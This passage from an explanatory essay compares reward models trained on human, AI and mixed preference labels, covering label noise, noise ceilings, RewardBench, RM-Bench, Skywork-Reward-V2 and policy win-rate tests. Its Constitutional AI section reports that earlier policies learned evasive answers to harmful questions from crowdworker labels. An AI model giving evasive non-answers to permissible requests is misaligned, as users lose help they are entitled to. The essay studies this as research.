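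Repeated labels are useful because developers can't estimate q from single ones. With one label per pair, a model that scores 78% might be 90% accurate with noisy labels or 78% accurate with perfect ones. Repeated labels can also separate the causes of disagreement. Here are the three explanations of the 74.5% again, with what a developer would see after asking the same person twice and after asking five people once each.

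| Cause of the disagreement | Same person repeats their choice | Five people unanimous | Five people split 3–2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness on 30% of pairs | 74.5% | 44% | 16% |
| A 15% minority taste on every pair | 100% | 44% | 16% |
| Toss-ups on 51% of pairs | 74.5% | 52% | 32% |

Real data will mix differences in taste, carelessness and close calls, but the table shows why a developer needs both kinds of repetition. Only repeat labels from the same person can distinguish taste from carelessness. Distinguishing carelessness from close calls requires several people to label the same pairs, because close calls concentrate disagreement on certain pairs.

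In *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016), annotators agreed with their own earlier labels more often than with one another's in every dataset except one, which contained many low-quality annotations. So some of the disagreement in that study came from stable differences between people. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (2021), Gordon, Zhou and colleagues use annotators' self-consistency to separate stable opinions from noise before they score a classifier. They do this because classifiers for tasks such as spotting toxic comments often do well on standard metrics but badly with users.

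Developers more often check annotators against an expert. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, explain why this works badly for preferences. They model an annotator who pays attention with probability η and otherwise tosses a coin. If a share p of attentive people would choose answer A, and the expert chooses A with probability e, the annotator agrees with the expert with probability

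½ + 2η(p − ½)(e − ½).

If an attentive annotator and an expert each have a 60% chance of preferring response A, they agree 52% of the time, while someone tossing a coin agrees with the expert 50% of the time. Liu, Wang and colleagues estimated that for three of four preference datasets, an expert would have to check between 100 and 500 labels to tell a careful annotator from a careless one with reasonable confidence. This estimate assumes the best case, in which the expert knows how divided people are on every pair. They recommend instead repeating some pairs in an annotator's queue.

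### The noise ceiling

The noise ceiling is the highest agreement that a model could reach when annotators disagree with one another. In *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (2022), Richie, Grover and Tsui used simulations to show that a model can score higher than the annotators' rate of agreement with one another, especially when the annotators are noisy. The Twitter study hypothesized that this rate was the ceiling.

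The reason is that when two annotators disagree, either may have made the error, whereas a perfect model makes none. For each pair, let c be the share of people who choose the more popular answer, and let s = 2c − 1, which is 0 for a toss-up and 1 for a unanimous choice. The best possible model always picks the popular answer, so it agrees with a random annotator on a share c of the time, and

ceiling = (1 + average of s) / 2, while annotator agreement = (1 + average of s²) / 2.

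Since s is never above 1, s² is never above s, so the ceiling is at least as high as the annotators' agreement rate. The ceiling is at most (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2, the value of q from the earlier formula. An agreement rate of 76% puts the ceiling between 76% and 86%. It is 76% if every pair is either obvious or a toss-up, and 86% if people split in the same proportion on every pair. The human-trained summarisation model of Lee and colleagues agreed with 79.3% of held-out labels, which is above the 76% agreement rate but still within this range.

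Researchers who have several labels per pair can estimate the ceiling by leaving out one rater at a time and checking how often that person agrees with the majority of the others. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) reports a version that excludes the person's own judgments as a lower bound on the noise ceiling, and one that includes them as an upper bound.

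The difference can be large. Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *TASTE*, had panels of five professional designers compare AI-generated graphic designs. All five agreed on 17.3% of pairs, four against one on 36.1%, and three against two on 46.6%. They give a leave-one-out ceiling of 74.1%, which is the average share of votes in the majority:

0.173 × 1 + 0.361 × 0.8 + 0.466 × 0.6 = 0.741.

This formula counts each designer's own vote, so five people tossing coins would score about 69%. If the left-out designer is compared only with the other four, and a 2–2 tie counts as half, a 4–1 split still contributes 0.8, but a 3–2 split contributes 0.3. The ceiling then drops to about 60%, and people tossing coins score 50%, as they should.

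That changes how good Zhu and colleagues' reward model looks. The model agreed with the panel's majority on 61.1% of pairs, which they place 13 points below the ceiling. Compared with the corrected figure, it looks about as good as one designer. A fair comparison, though, would score the model against the same four votes as the left-out designer.

A similar mismatch can make an AI judge look better than people. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people labelled 168 images. Pairs of them agreed 57.6% of the time on average, while an AI judge matched their majority label 67.9% of the time. The judge had an easier target, because a majority is steadier than one person. When compared with individual annotators, the judge's agreement was above the human average but within the human range.

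Using the same labels to estimate the ceiling and score the model partly fits the ceiling to the noise in those labels. To avoid this, Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, splits each text's annotators into two groups, estimates the ceiling from one and scores the classifier against the other. Inoshita treats a score clearly above the ceiling as a warning that the ceiling may be too low, the test labels may have leaked into training, or the model and the ceiling may have been scored by different rules. Zhu and colleagues similarly call any accuracy above 78% on their data suspect.

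With few labels per item, the ceiling is still very uncertain even after splitting. Inoshita's main dataset had about 3.4 annotators per text. The estimated share of one classifier's errors that no model could avoid ranged from 38% to 103%, depending on the statistical method, and Inoshita considers it safe to claim only that the share is at least about 33%. Preference datasets often have one label per pair, so a developer who wants a ceiling has to collect repeated labels on a sample.

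### Random errors in the training labels

Label noise hides differences between reward models when it is in the test set, but it can also create differences when it is in the training set. To measure the effect of training noise, Shen and colleagues took four public preference datasets, swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a random share of the pairs, and trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. They report that performance on held-out pairs and on a public benchmark was unaffected until 30 to 40% of the labels had been flipped.

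"Unaffected" is an overstatement. With 30% of the training labels deliberately flipped, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their peak held-out accuracy, depending on the dataset and model. A model that peaks at 70% would lose about 3.5 to 15 points, and even the smallest of these losses would exceed a 2-point margin. Still, the models held up well for training data with so many wrong labels.

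Their confidence changed much more clearly. As the share of flipped labels rose, the probability the models gave the preferred answer drifted towards 0.5. This is the shrinking gap from the Bradley-Terry example. On one dataset the calibration error, the average distance between a model's stated probability and how often it is right, fell from 0.183 to 0.086 when 30% of the labels were flipped. The original model had been overconfident, so the noise brought its probabilities closer to how often it was right. A developer who looked only at accuracy would miss this change, which matters for PPO.

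Part of the robustness comes from having plenty of data. Flipping 30% of labels multiplies the lead of the better answer in the votes by 0.4, so measuring that lead equally well takes roughly six times as many pairs, by the same arithmetic as for test labels. The datasets ranged from 30,000 to 200,000 pairs, and Shen and colleagues found that 10,000 were often enough for good benchmark results. A model trained on a small set of human labels has much less data to spare. The experiment also covers only random errors, not systematic ones.

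### When steadier AI labels could beat human ones

The human-trained reference learns from noisy labels, so a mixed-label model could beat it if the AI judge matches the settled preference more often than a single annotator does. If the judge's and annotators' errors are independent, repeated labels can be used to check whether the judge agrees with an annotator more often than two annotators agree with each other.

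The judge's agreement with people means little without knowing how often people agree with each other. Gemini 3 Flash agreed with Arena users on 68% of pairs. If those users label 85% of pairs correctly (q = 0.85), the attenuation formula puts the judge's true accuracy at about 76%, worse than a single user's. But chatbot users vote casually, and q might be only 0.75, in which case two users would agree on 62.5% of pairs. The judge's true accuracy would then be 86%, better than a single user's.

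An AI judge can be more accurate per label than human annotators and still produce worse training data if its mistakes are systematic. Suppose that on each type of question, 60% of human labels go to the answer that the panel would settle on. The majority of the labels then matches the panel's answer about 73% of the time with 10 labelled pairs of a type, and about 98% of the time with 100. An AI judge that errs consistently is either right or wrong about a whole type. If it is right about 85% of the types, it is more accurate than the human majority where there are 10 pairs of each type and less accurate where there are 100. So a mixed-label model is most likely to outperform a human-trained one on rare topics, and a test set made up mostly of common topics would hide this advantage.

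There is little direct evidence that AI labels are steadier in this useful sense. As Shen and colleagues flipped more training labels, the confidence of models trained on Anthropic's human-labelled helpfulness and harmlessness data collapsed faster than that of models trained on UltraFeedback, which has AI-made labels. They suspected that the human labels were noisier to begin with. But the human-labelled dataset also contained many more pairs of similar answers, which are harder to judge, so the source of the labels may not explain the difference.

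Quan added AI labels to human ones, and accuracy on roleplay conversations rose from 56% to 68%. The AI judge compared answers on six qualities, and Quan kept only the verdicts that stayed the same when the order of the answers was swapped. However, the final model also combined six specially trained copies of the network and had seen more human labels than the 56% version, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the AI labels.

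An AI judge can also give steady answers because it favors one position. In Zhu and colleagues' tests on graphic design, six vision-language models chose the same position on 44 to 87% of pairs after the two images were swapped. After correction for this bias, they agreed with the designers only 51 to 54% of the time. When people are divided on a pair, a consistent AI label reflects only one side. Zhang and colleagues found that AI judges regularly pick a winner where annotators disagree, and that reward models do much the same. One reward model, trained to predict 1-to-5 ratings, scored the two answers an average of 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed and 1.22 points apart when they were divided.

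### Shared annotators and shared biases

The attenuation formula requires label errors to be independent of the model's errors. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) treats accuracy against combined human labels as a lower bound on true accuracy, and when errors are independent, noisy labels make a decent model look worse than it is. Shared errors can make it look better than it is. Suppose a model is right on 80% of pairs and the labels are right on 85%. They agree on 71% of pairs if their errors are independent, but on 95% if every wrong label falls on a pair the model also gets wrong.

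Errors overlap in this way when the same people label the training and test data. *Posthoc Verification and the Fallibility of the Ground Truth* (2021) notes that a handful of annotators often produce most of a dataset, and that their biases can badly hurt a model's performance on other data. *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification* (2024) reports that experts usually agree on 82 to 88% of brain recordings. The models exceeded that range on a dataset labelled by a single team, because a model can learn to reproduce one team's judgment.

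This biases the comparison towards the human-trained reference. Suppose the annotators like bullet points, and on 4% of pairs this leads them to choose an answer that most users would reject. Suppose also that the reference learns this preference from 100,000 of their labels, but the mixed-label model, trained on only 10,000, doesn't. If the two are otherwise equal, the mixed-label model trails by 4 points on test labels from the same annotators and leads by 4 points on labels from ordinary users. Splitting the annotators to compute a ceiling doesn't remove the problem, since the model may have trained on labels from both groups, as Inoshita acknowledges.

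The test can also favour the mixed-label model if the test labels lean towards the AI judge. This can happen when annotators see an AI's suggestion before they choose, or when an AI flags labels for them to reconsider. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), which builds a multilingual test set, used GPT-5.2 to flag possible problems for its annotators, but it reports their agreement from before that review. Test labels for a mixed-label model need the same precaution, especially if the reviewing AI also labelled the training data.

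If people and the AI judge share a bias, both reward models learn it and the test labels favour it, so the models score about the same. The most obvious candidate is a preference for longer answers. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, looked for such errors in Anthropic's helpfulness data by estimating how much each training label helps or harms a reward model on a set of trusted pairs. In tests with deliberately corrupted labels, they used trusted pairs in which the better answer was also short, so that labels favouring length for its own sake stood out. When they applied the method to the original data, human annotators judged 47 of 100 flagged labels to be wrong. These were the most suspicious labels, so the error rate in the whole dataset is presumably much lower.

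Test pairs in which the preferred response is concise would expose a shared length bias in the same way. To account for habits peculiar to the training annotators, evaluators can have people who did not work on the training data label part of the test set, then report the gap between the two models separately for each group of annotators. If the mixed-label model trails the human-trained model by 3 points on the old annotators' labels and by 1 point on the new annotators' labels, about 2 points of the gap come from the human-trained model having learned the old annotators' habits. Each gap must be measured on thousands of pairs before a 2-point difference between them is meaningful, but both groups can label the same pairs.

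## Scores on fixed reward-model benchmarks

Held-out human labels are noisy, and each developer uses a different set. If one reward model agrees with 79% of people's choices between summaries and another agrees with 68% of their choices between chatbot answers, the two figures don't show which model is better. A fixed benchmark avoids both problems by using a public set of prompts with answers its makers have already ranked. Benchmark accuracy is the share of prompts on which a reward model gives the designated better answer the highest score. However, the makers have to choose questions whose answers can be ranked without much dispute, and this changes what the benchmark measures.

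### RewardBench and RM-Bench

*Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced RewardBench, which became the most widely used benchmark of this kind. Its core has 2,985 prompts, each with one better and one worse answer, in four sections. Chat (358 pairs) mostly pairs a strong model's answer with a much weaker model's. Chat Hard (456) has answers that are closer in quality, plus trick answers that look good but respond to a slightly different prompt. Safety (740) pairs refusals with harmful answers and includes harmless prompts that a model should answer. Reasoning (1,431) pairs correct code and mathematics with versions that contain errors.

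A fifth section, Prior Sets, adds about 17,200 pairs from older preference datasets. Lambert and colleagues gave it half the weight of each other section, citing noise as one reason, so only a ninth of the original score came from human choices. Later scores seem to leave the section out. One Llama 3 reward model scored 83.6 in Lambert and colleagues' 2024 table and 84.7 in another group's 2025 table, and 84.7 is exactly the average of its scores on the other four sections.

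Some of the core was easy from the start. Of the 20 best open models in 2024, 18 scored above 90% on Chat. A reward model can score that high by recognising the style of a strong model, without checking whether the answer is right.

In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) made this shortcut harder to use by having GPT-4o write both answers for most prompts. In the chat section, they inserted factual errors into the worse answer and had people check both. For code and mathematics, they used unit tests and known solutions to determine which answer was correct. They produced each answer in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. "Hard accuracy" is a reward model's accuracy on comparisons in which the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. A leading reward model scored 46.6% on these, which is worse than guessing.

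One of their examples shows how this happens. A reward model gave 4.48 to a correct answer saying that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. It gave 4.47 to the same sentence with "entanglement" in place of "superposition", and 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong answer. This is a useful test for a mixed-label reward model, which is likely to pick up a preference for length from an AI judge. Such a model could match the human-trained reference when both answers have the same style but score lower when the wrong one is longer.

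### Where RewardBench 2 gets its labels

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench with 1,865 prompts, about 70% of which are previously unreleased questions that people had typed to chatbots. In five of its six domains, the reward model has to score one right answer above three wrong ones, so guessing gives 25% instead of 50%, which spreads the scores out. For example, a model that knows the answer to 60% of questions and guesses the rest gets 80% with two answers per question but 70% with four.

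The sixth domain, Ties, has prompts with many right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". Its score combines whether every right answer outscores every wrong one with whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right answers. This is the only part of the benchmark that depends on the size of the reward gaps, which matters for PPO.

| Domain | Prompts | What settles the label |
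|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | GPT-4o sorts answers into accurate and inaccurate, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet has to pick the same best answer |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Code checks a rule such as "Answer without the letter u", and the researchers check that obeying it did not spoil the answer |
| Mathematics | 183 | The most common answer among many model samples becomes the reference, and the researchers check every item |
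| Safety | 450 | GPT-4o applies written rubrics on when to refuse, and people check every item |
| Focus | 495 | The wrong answers respond to an altered prompt; the researchers checked the method but not each item |
| Ties | 102 | The researchers wrote the items with help from AI models |

Some wrong answers in Factuality also come from models given a system prompt (a standing instruction that precedes the user's question) to include subtle errors. Reward models detected these errors more easily than ones that arose naturally.

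People checked individual items in four of the domains, which hold 895 of the 1,865 prompts, to see whether an answer was correct, followed the rule or refused properly. No domain records which of two acceptable answers people prefer. Malik and colleagues omitted this deliberately because they consider pairwise preferences too subjective to serve as a target. They also left out safety topics on which users disagree. The benchmark is therefore good at catching a reward model that rewards false statements, but it gives little information about tone, tact or how much detail people want.

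The overall score is the plain average of the six domain scores, so one Ties prompt counts almost five times as much as one Focus prompt. The average is therefore about as precise as one taken over 1,300 equally weighted prompts. Suppose a mixed-label model and its reference were equally good, but exactly one of them was right on 15% of the prompts in every domain. The mixed-label model would then pass a non-inferiority test with a 2-point margin only about 58% of the time.

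### When human votes and verified answers disagree

Correctness and preference differ enough to reverse a ranking. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on each of about 40 public preference datasets with the same procedure. One dataset has 270,000 pairs labeled by GPT-4o, and another has 100,000 votes by Arena users. They tested the models on RewardBench 2 and on 16,000 other Arena votes, which are part of the Preference Proxy Evaluations benchmark.

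| Training labels | RewardBench 2 | Arena votes |
|---|---|---|
| 270,000 from GPT-4o | 64.8 | 63.9 |
| 100,000 from Arena users | 52.2 | 69.4 |

The model trained on AI labels is 12.6 points ahead on one test and 5.5 points behind on the other. The training datasets also differ in prompts, answers and size, so these results don't isolate the effect of the label source. One test also came from the same site as the human-trained model's training data, which gave that model an advantage. Still, a developer who reported only one test could conclude that AI labels are better or worse than human labels, depending on the test.

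QRM-Gemma-2-27B, an openly available reward model, is an even clearer example. It scored 94.4 on RewardBench and 76.7 on RewardBench 2, close to the top of both, but chose the answer that people preferred in only 52.3% of the Arena votes.

Malik and colleagues report a much more reassuring figure, a correlation of 0.89 between RewardBench 2 and the Arena votes across 17 of their own reward models. Three of those models did badly on nearly everything because the researchers had deliberately trained them on reversed labels. Without those three, the correlation in the published scores falls to about 0.46. So both tests can detect a broken reward model, but their scores agree much less on which of two decent ones is better.

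### How Skywork-Reward-V2 mixes human and AI labels

The most prominent mixed-label model on these benchmarks is Skywork-Reward-V2, which the company Skywork AI trained with a small set of human labels and a very large set of AI ones. Liu, Zeng and colleagues gathered 40 million existing preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and processed them in two stages. (A later version of the paper has the title *Human-AI Curation Synergy*.)

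The first stage ran for eight rounds and produced about a million pairs. In each round, the researchers trained a reward model on the AI-labelled pairs and tested it on the human-labelled ones. When it chose the wrong answer, they pulled up to eight similar pairs from the unchecked pool. When it was right but unsure, they pulled fewer, down to a single pair at 90% confidence. A group of language models then labelled the new pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples.

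The second stage covered the remaining tens of millions of pairs, none of which had an original human label, and no people took part. If the reward model from the first stage agreed with a pair's existing label, the researchers kept the pair. Otherwise, the AI judges decided. The researchers also trained a "gold" reward model on only the human-verified pairs and used it as a second filter, leaving about 26 million pairs.

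Human annotators fully verified fewer than 500,000 pairs. Their pace of 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week over nine months suggests the number was closer to 100,000, or about 0.4% of the final training set. Their verification was also not purely human, because they could consult search engines and leading AI models as long as they made the final decision themselves.

The 8-billion-parameter model trained on the 26 million pairs scored 84.1 on RewardBench 2, ranking first in the table that Malik and colleagues published. A 72-billion-parameter AI judge that scores answers against written checks got 82.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got 79.5. All these models are from 2025, and newer ones may well do better. An experimental version of the 8-billion-parameter model, also trained on discarded pairs with their labels reversed, reached 86.5.

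The choice of starting network matters about as much to this lead as the labels do. When Liu, Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the same 26 million pairs, it scored 78.2, about 6 points lower than the Llama version, which is the same size. Training settings can matter even more. Malik and colleagues trained one network on one dataset with three learning rates and one to three passes through the data, and the scores ranged from 49.8 to 63.5. A comparison of label sources therefore needs the same network and equally careful tuning on both sides, which a leaderboard doesn't provide.

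### The missing human-trained reference

The paper's ablations, experiments that remove one part of a method to see what it contributes, include controlled comparisons. They use an earlier version of the data and the average score over several benchmarks, excluding RewardBench 2, which had not yet come out. Adding 12 million unfiltered pairs to the starting data produced no improvement over the first model.

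Human labels helped. After eight rounds, the full first stage scored 79.0, while a version whose AI judges saw no human-labelled examples scored 74.2. The version without them is the AI-only baseline.

The "gold" reward model is the small human-only model, but Liu, Zeng and colleagues used it as a filter and did not report its benchmark scores. They had people check a sample of the filtering decisions. On pairs that the gold model alone would have kept, people agreed with the label 84% of the time, against 78% for the first-stage model trained on AI labels. The few human labels alone may therefore account for a good part of the result, although the comparison favours the gold model if the people checking it followed the same instructions as those who labelled its training data.

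No ablation includes a human-trained reference of equal size. The closest comparison is a first-round experiment in which either people or AI judges filtered the same random sample of new pairs. Human filtering raised the average score by 2.3 points over the starting model. AI judges raised it by 0.1 on their own and by 0.9 when given human-labelled examples. This suggests that replacing people gives a smaller improvement, but the filtered sets differed in size, and all the models shared the same starting data.

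Training a reference model on human labels for all 26 million pairs was impractical. At the researchers' estimate of $0.10 to $0.70 per pair, the labels would have cost between $2.6 million and $18 million, and their annotators would have needed more than 160 years. The researchers did have AI judges relabel the smaller set of human-verified pairs. On questions with an objective answer, the judges matched 75% of the human labels without human examples and 93% with them. On subjective questions, they matched 63% and 84%. Training one reward model on each set of labels would have given a direct comparison on the same pairs at low cost.

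The researchers would also have had to choose which human labels to use. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, training on their labels raised the average score from 71.0 to 71.4. The score was 72.1 when annotators had AI-written notes on what a good answer needed, and 74.2 with the full procedure, which included search engines and AI assistants. A mixed-label model that scored 73 would therefore score higher than the references trained on the first two kinds of human label but lower than the one trained on the third.

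The score of 84.1 shows that a recipe with very few human labels can produce high accuracy on verified questions. Without a reference model trained entirely on careful human labels, it doesn't show how much accuracy was lost by using AI labels. If the reference would also have scored 84, the AI labels didn't lower the score, and if it would have scored 90, they lowered it by about 6 points.

### How the choice of test changes the winner

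Mahan and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison, in which all models started from the same 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. They trained Bradley-Terry reward models on UltraFeedback, a set of 61,000 AI-labeled pairs, and tested them on held-out pairs from that set (familiar data) and on RewardBench (unfamiliar data). They also used the Llama model without further training as a judge, asking it to reason before choosing and taking a majority vote over 32 attempts.

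The trained reward models were correct on about 73 to 74% of the held-out UltraFeedback pairs, and the judge on 67.75%. On RewardBench, the judge scored 75.18%. The paper introduces trained judges, which are language models that learn to reason about preferences. On unfamiliar data, these beat the untrained judge by 2 to 6% and the Bradley-Terry models by 10 to 45%. Those ranges imply that the untrained judge also beat the Bradley-Terry models on unfamiliar data, the reverse of the UltraFeedback ranking.

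The judge's prompt also affects its score. When the same Llama model had to choose without reasoning first, it scored only 52.25% on UltraFeedback and 60.60% on RewardBench. A developer who used only this prompt would have found AI judges weak on both kinds of data.

The reversal likely happened because the trained reward models learned the habits of the AI that labelled UltraFeedback. A human-trained reference can likewise learn the habits of its annotators, so it could beat the mixed-label model on held-out labels and still score lower on a benchmark. Mahan and colleagues don't test this directly, because an AI model labelled their familiar data.

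### Saturation and leakage

The top open model on RewardBench scored 89.0 in 2024, and by 2025 the experimental Skywork model had reached 97.8. At that level, a model gets only about 65 of the 2,985 prompts wrong, and some of those may be mislabeled. Any two models that score above 95% are within 5 points of each other, so similar scores in that range are very weak evidence that a mixed-label model matches a human-trained reference.

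Liu, Zeng and colleagues compared 31 open reward models and found that those scoring above 90 on RewardBench did not consistently score higher on newer benchmarks than those scoring about 80. Sixteen of the top 20 used the same base model, directly or indirectly, or very similar training data. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the old and new benchmarks were less closely correlated for outside models than for the ones they had trained themselves. They suspect that outside developers had tuned their models to the old benchmark.

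Leakage is a more direct problem. RewardBench took many of its prompts from public test sets, which can end up in training data. RewardBench 2 mostly uses new prompts, checked against 20 common evaluations, but these can also leak once the benchmark is public. Liu, Zeng and colleagues removed every training pair that shared a run of 13 words with a benchmark prompt. They later searched prompts and answers for shared runs as short as five words, had an AI model examine the matches, and found no real contamination.

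Searching for word sequences from the benchmark can't catch paraphrases. AI labels may also leak information about the benchmark in a way that no search of the training pairs would reveal. If the AI judge saw the benchmark during its own training, it could label similar pairs correctly for that reason and pass the advantage on to the reward model. A private test set would guard against this better than any filter.

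### Test labels that come from the same AI judge

Even without leakage, RewardBench 2's Factuality labels can favor a reward model that copies GPT-4o's mistakes. GPT-4o judged every item first, and the researchers discarded the roughly 30% on which Claude disagreed, so GPT-4o's verdict counts as correct on every remaining item. If both judges are wrong on 5% of those items, a perfect fact-checker would score 95%, while a reward model that had copied GPT-4o's mistakes could score 100%.

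The published scores are consistent with this worry. Malik and colleagues trained five networks of 7 to 8 billion parameters, once on the 270,000 GPT-4o labels and once on a curated mixture of 80,000 pairs from several sources. On Factuality, every network scored 8.5 to 13 points higher when trained on the GPT-4o labels. In mathematics, where the researchers had checked each item by hand, neither dataset consistently led to higher scores, and on Focus and Safety the curated mixture did so for every network.

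This doesn't prove that shared mistakes caused the lead, since the GPT-4o dataset is also more than three times as large and may contain more pairs where the better answer depends on facts. Having people fact-check a few hundred Factuality items would separate these explanations, because a lead that came from GPT-4o's errors should shrink once the fact-checkers correct them. The same check would be useful for Skywork-Reward-V2 because GPT-4o was one of the models that labelled its training data.

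### The case for a shared test set

Defenders of benchmarks can reply that reward models are only comparable on a shared, verified test set. Private sets of human labels differ in difficulty and noise, and outsiders usually can't rerun the test. Malik and colleagues report that RewardBench 2 takes about 8 minutes to run on a model with 8 billion parameters, so anyone with the hardware can check a reported score.

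Verified labels also make each item more informative, because they largely avoid the noise that shrinks the measured gap between two models. They can catch errors that few casual voters would notice, such as "entanglement" where the answer should have said "superposition".

This is a good argument, and it is strongest when the developer has a human-trained reference. If both models start from the same network and get the same pairs and the same amount of tuning, then the network and any benchmark prompts that leaked into those pairs should affect both scores similarly. But any advantage from sharing a judge with the benchmark remains, because only the mixed-label model learned from that judge.

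A developer can look for that advantage by comparing the two models' scores in each domain. If the mixed-label model leads on Factuality but not on instruction following, where code determines the label, the shared judge may explain the lead. But the domains are small. With 160 instruction-following prompts and 15% discordance, the standard error of the difference is about 3 points, so a gap of less than 6 points in that domain could easily be chance.

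## Comparing policies trained on human, AI and mixed labels

Benchmark accuracy and agreement with held-out labels measure the reward model, but users interact only with the policy. The most direct test of a mixed-label reward model is therefore to compare a policy trained with it to one trained with the human-label reward model. Few researchers have done this with a mixture of human and AI labels, though several have run similar comparisons.

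### Changing only the labels

The test works best when the labels are the only difference between the reward models and between the policies trained with them. Both policies start from the same model and train on the same prompts, with the same algorithm and the same penalty for drifting from that model. They then answer new prompts at the same temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. Judges pick the better answer without knowing which policy wrote which.

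Formatting can reveal to raters which policy wrote a summary. Lee and colleagues noticed that their trained policies often ended summaries with stray full stops or spaces, so they removed these before raters saw the summaries.

"The same tuning" is harder to define, because settings that suit clean labels may not suit noisy ones. Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, used DPO to train a small policy on noisy machine-made labels and compared it with one trained on the dataset's original labels. The noisy-label policy won 17% of comparisons and lost 63%. With the strongest setting of label smoothing, which makes the loss allow for some wrong labels, it won 25% and lost 33%, and the rest were tied. Equally careful tuning may therefore give the two policies different settings.

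Results also vary between training runs of the same recipe. In *Direct Advantage Regression*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained summarisation policies with several algorithms, three runs each. PPO's win rate against reference summaries was 65.9%, plus or minus 5.2 points, while another algorithm's varied by only 0.35 points. If the 5.2 is a standard deviation, the difference in win rate between single PPO runs of two recipes has a standard error of about 7 points, before adding any noise from the judge.

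### Win rates, ties and votes

Judges can compare the mixed-label policy with the reference policy directly, or compare each with a shared baseline, usually the starting model. Suppose the mixed-label policy beats the baseline on 71% of prompts and the reference policy beats it on 73%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the mixed-label policy would then win about 47.5% of head-to-head comparisons, 2.5 points below an even split. If the win rates were 89% and 91%, it would win about 44.5%. The same 2-point gap therefore reflects a larger difference between the policies when both beat the baseline more often.

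Comparing the two policies head-to-head also takes fewer votes. Detecting the gap between 71% and 73% by comparing each policy with the baseline takes about two and a half times as many prompts if the votes are independent, and two votes per prompt instead of one.

Comparing against the baseline is still useful for checking that training worked at all. Lee and colleagues tried a fourth dataset besides the three they reported on, and found that neither the human-feedback policy nor the AI-feedback policy meaningfully improved on the starting model once they corrected for length. Two policies that learned nothing will tie, and a developer who ran only the head-to-head comparison could mistake that tie for a match.

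The number of votes follows from the non-inferiority formula used for accuracy. With one vote per prompt and no ties, the variance of each vote is about 0.25. If the developer will accept a mixed-label policy that wins at least 45% of comparisons, a margin of 5 points, the test needs

6.18 × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 620 votes

for an 80% chance of passing when the policies are equally good. A margin of 2 points needs about 3,900.

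The developer should decide beforehand how to count ties. Lee and colleagues made raters rank the answers without ties. Galatolo and Beloucif allowed ties, and their main tables give a "win+tie" rate that counts every tie as a win, so two identical policies could score 100%. One of their policies has a win+tie rate of 55.2% against the baseline, but it won only 34.4% of comparisons, tied 20.8% and lost 44.8%. If each tie counts as half a win, its score is 44.8%.

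### Correcting for length

Trained policies often write longer answers, and judges often prefer longer answers. In the summarisation tests of He and colleagues, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, the policy that picked the best of several samples averaged 409 characters and beat the reference summaries 98% of the time. Another policy averaged 162 characters and won 80%. A third averaged 250 characters and matched the first policy's 98%, so length can't explain the whole gap, but the raw win rates aren't enough to tell how much of it length does explain.

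Lee and colleagues corrected for length by fitting a logistic regression that predicts whether one policy's answer beats another's from the ratio of their lengths, then taking the predicted win rate at a ratio of 1. The AI-feedback policy's win rate over the starting model fell from 71% to 59%, and the human-feedback policy's from 73% to 61%. So roughly half of each policy's lead over a 50% win rate was associated with longer answers.

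The correction also moved the head-to-head result from 50% to 47%, which is odd because the two policies' summaries averaged 164 and 161 characters. The method may explain part of this shift. If A's answer is twice as long as B's on half the prompts and half as long on the rest, neither policy is longer overall, but the average ratio is 1.25. The regression therefore treats a ratio of 1 as shorter than usual for A, and if raters like length, it predicts a win rate below 50% for A. Swapping the policies would put B at the same disadvantage. Using the logarithm of the ratio avoids this.

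A longer summary may be better because it covers more of the text, in which case correcting for length removes a real improvement. It is best to report both the corrected and uncorrected figures, or to train the policies to write answers of similar length.

### Constitutional AI

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), from Anthropic, is the best-known early comparison involving a mixed-label model. The researchers wanted an assistant that was harmless without being evasive, and they used no human labels for harmfulness. First, a helpful model answered prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, criticised its own answers against a written principle, and revised them. The researchers fine-tuned a model on the revised answers. That model then wrote pairs of answers to harmful prompts, and an AI judge chose the better one according to one of about ten principles. The researchers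 trained a single preference model (their name for a reward model) on a mixture of these AI labels and human labels for helpfulness, and used it for reinforcement learning.

Crowdworkers compared policies trained with AI harmlessness labels to policies trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The researchers turned the votes into Elo scores, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons. The policies trained with AI labels were less harmful at a given level of helpfulness, and crowdworkers preferred them to the human-label policies.

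This is a good result for a mixed-label model, but the policies differed in more than their labels. The AI-feedback policy started reinforcement learning from a model already trained on its own revisions, while the human-label policies did not. The crowdworkers' instructions had also changed. In the earlier work that produced the human labels, crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers to harmful questions. For the new comparison, the researchers told them to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, so policies that had learned to be evasive from the old labels were rated lower for it. Some of the AI-feedback policy's lead therefore comes from the change in instructions, and new human labels collected under the new instructions might have closed part of the gap.

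The mixture was also split by subject, so it doesn't show whether a few human labels and many AI labels on the same subject can match human labels alone. Bai and colleagues say in a footnote that they could have mixed both kinds of label for both subjects, but left out human harmlessness labels to demonstrate the technique.

### AI feedback against human feedback

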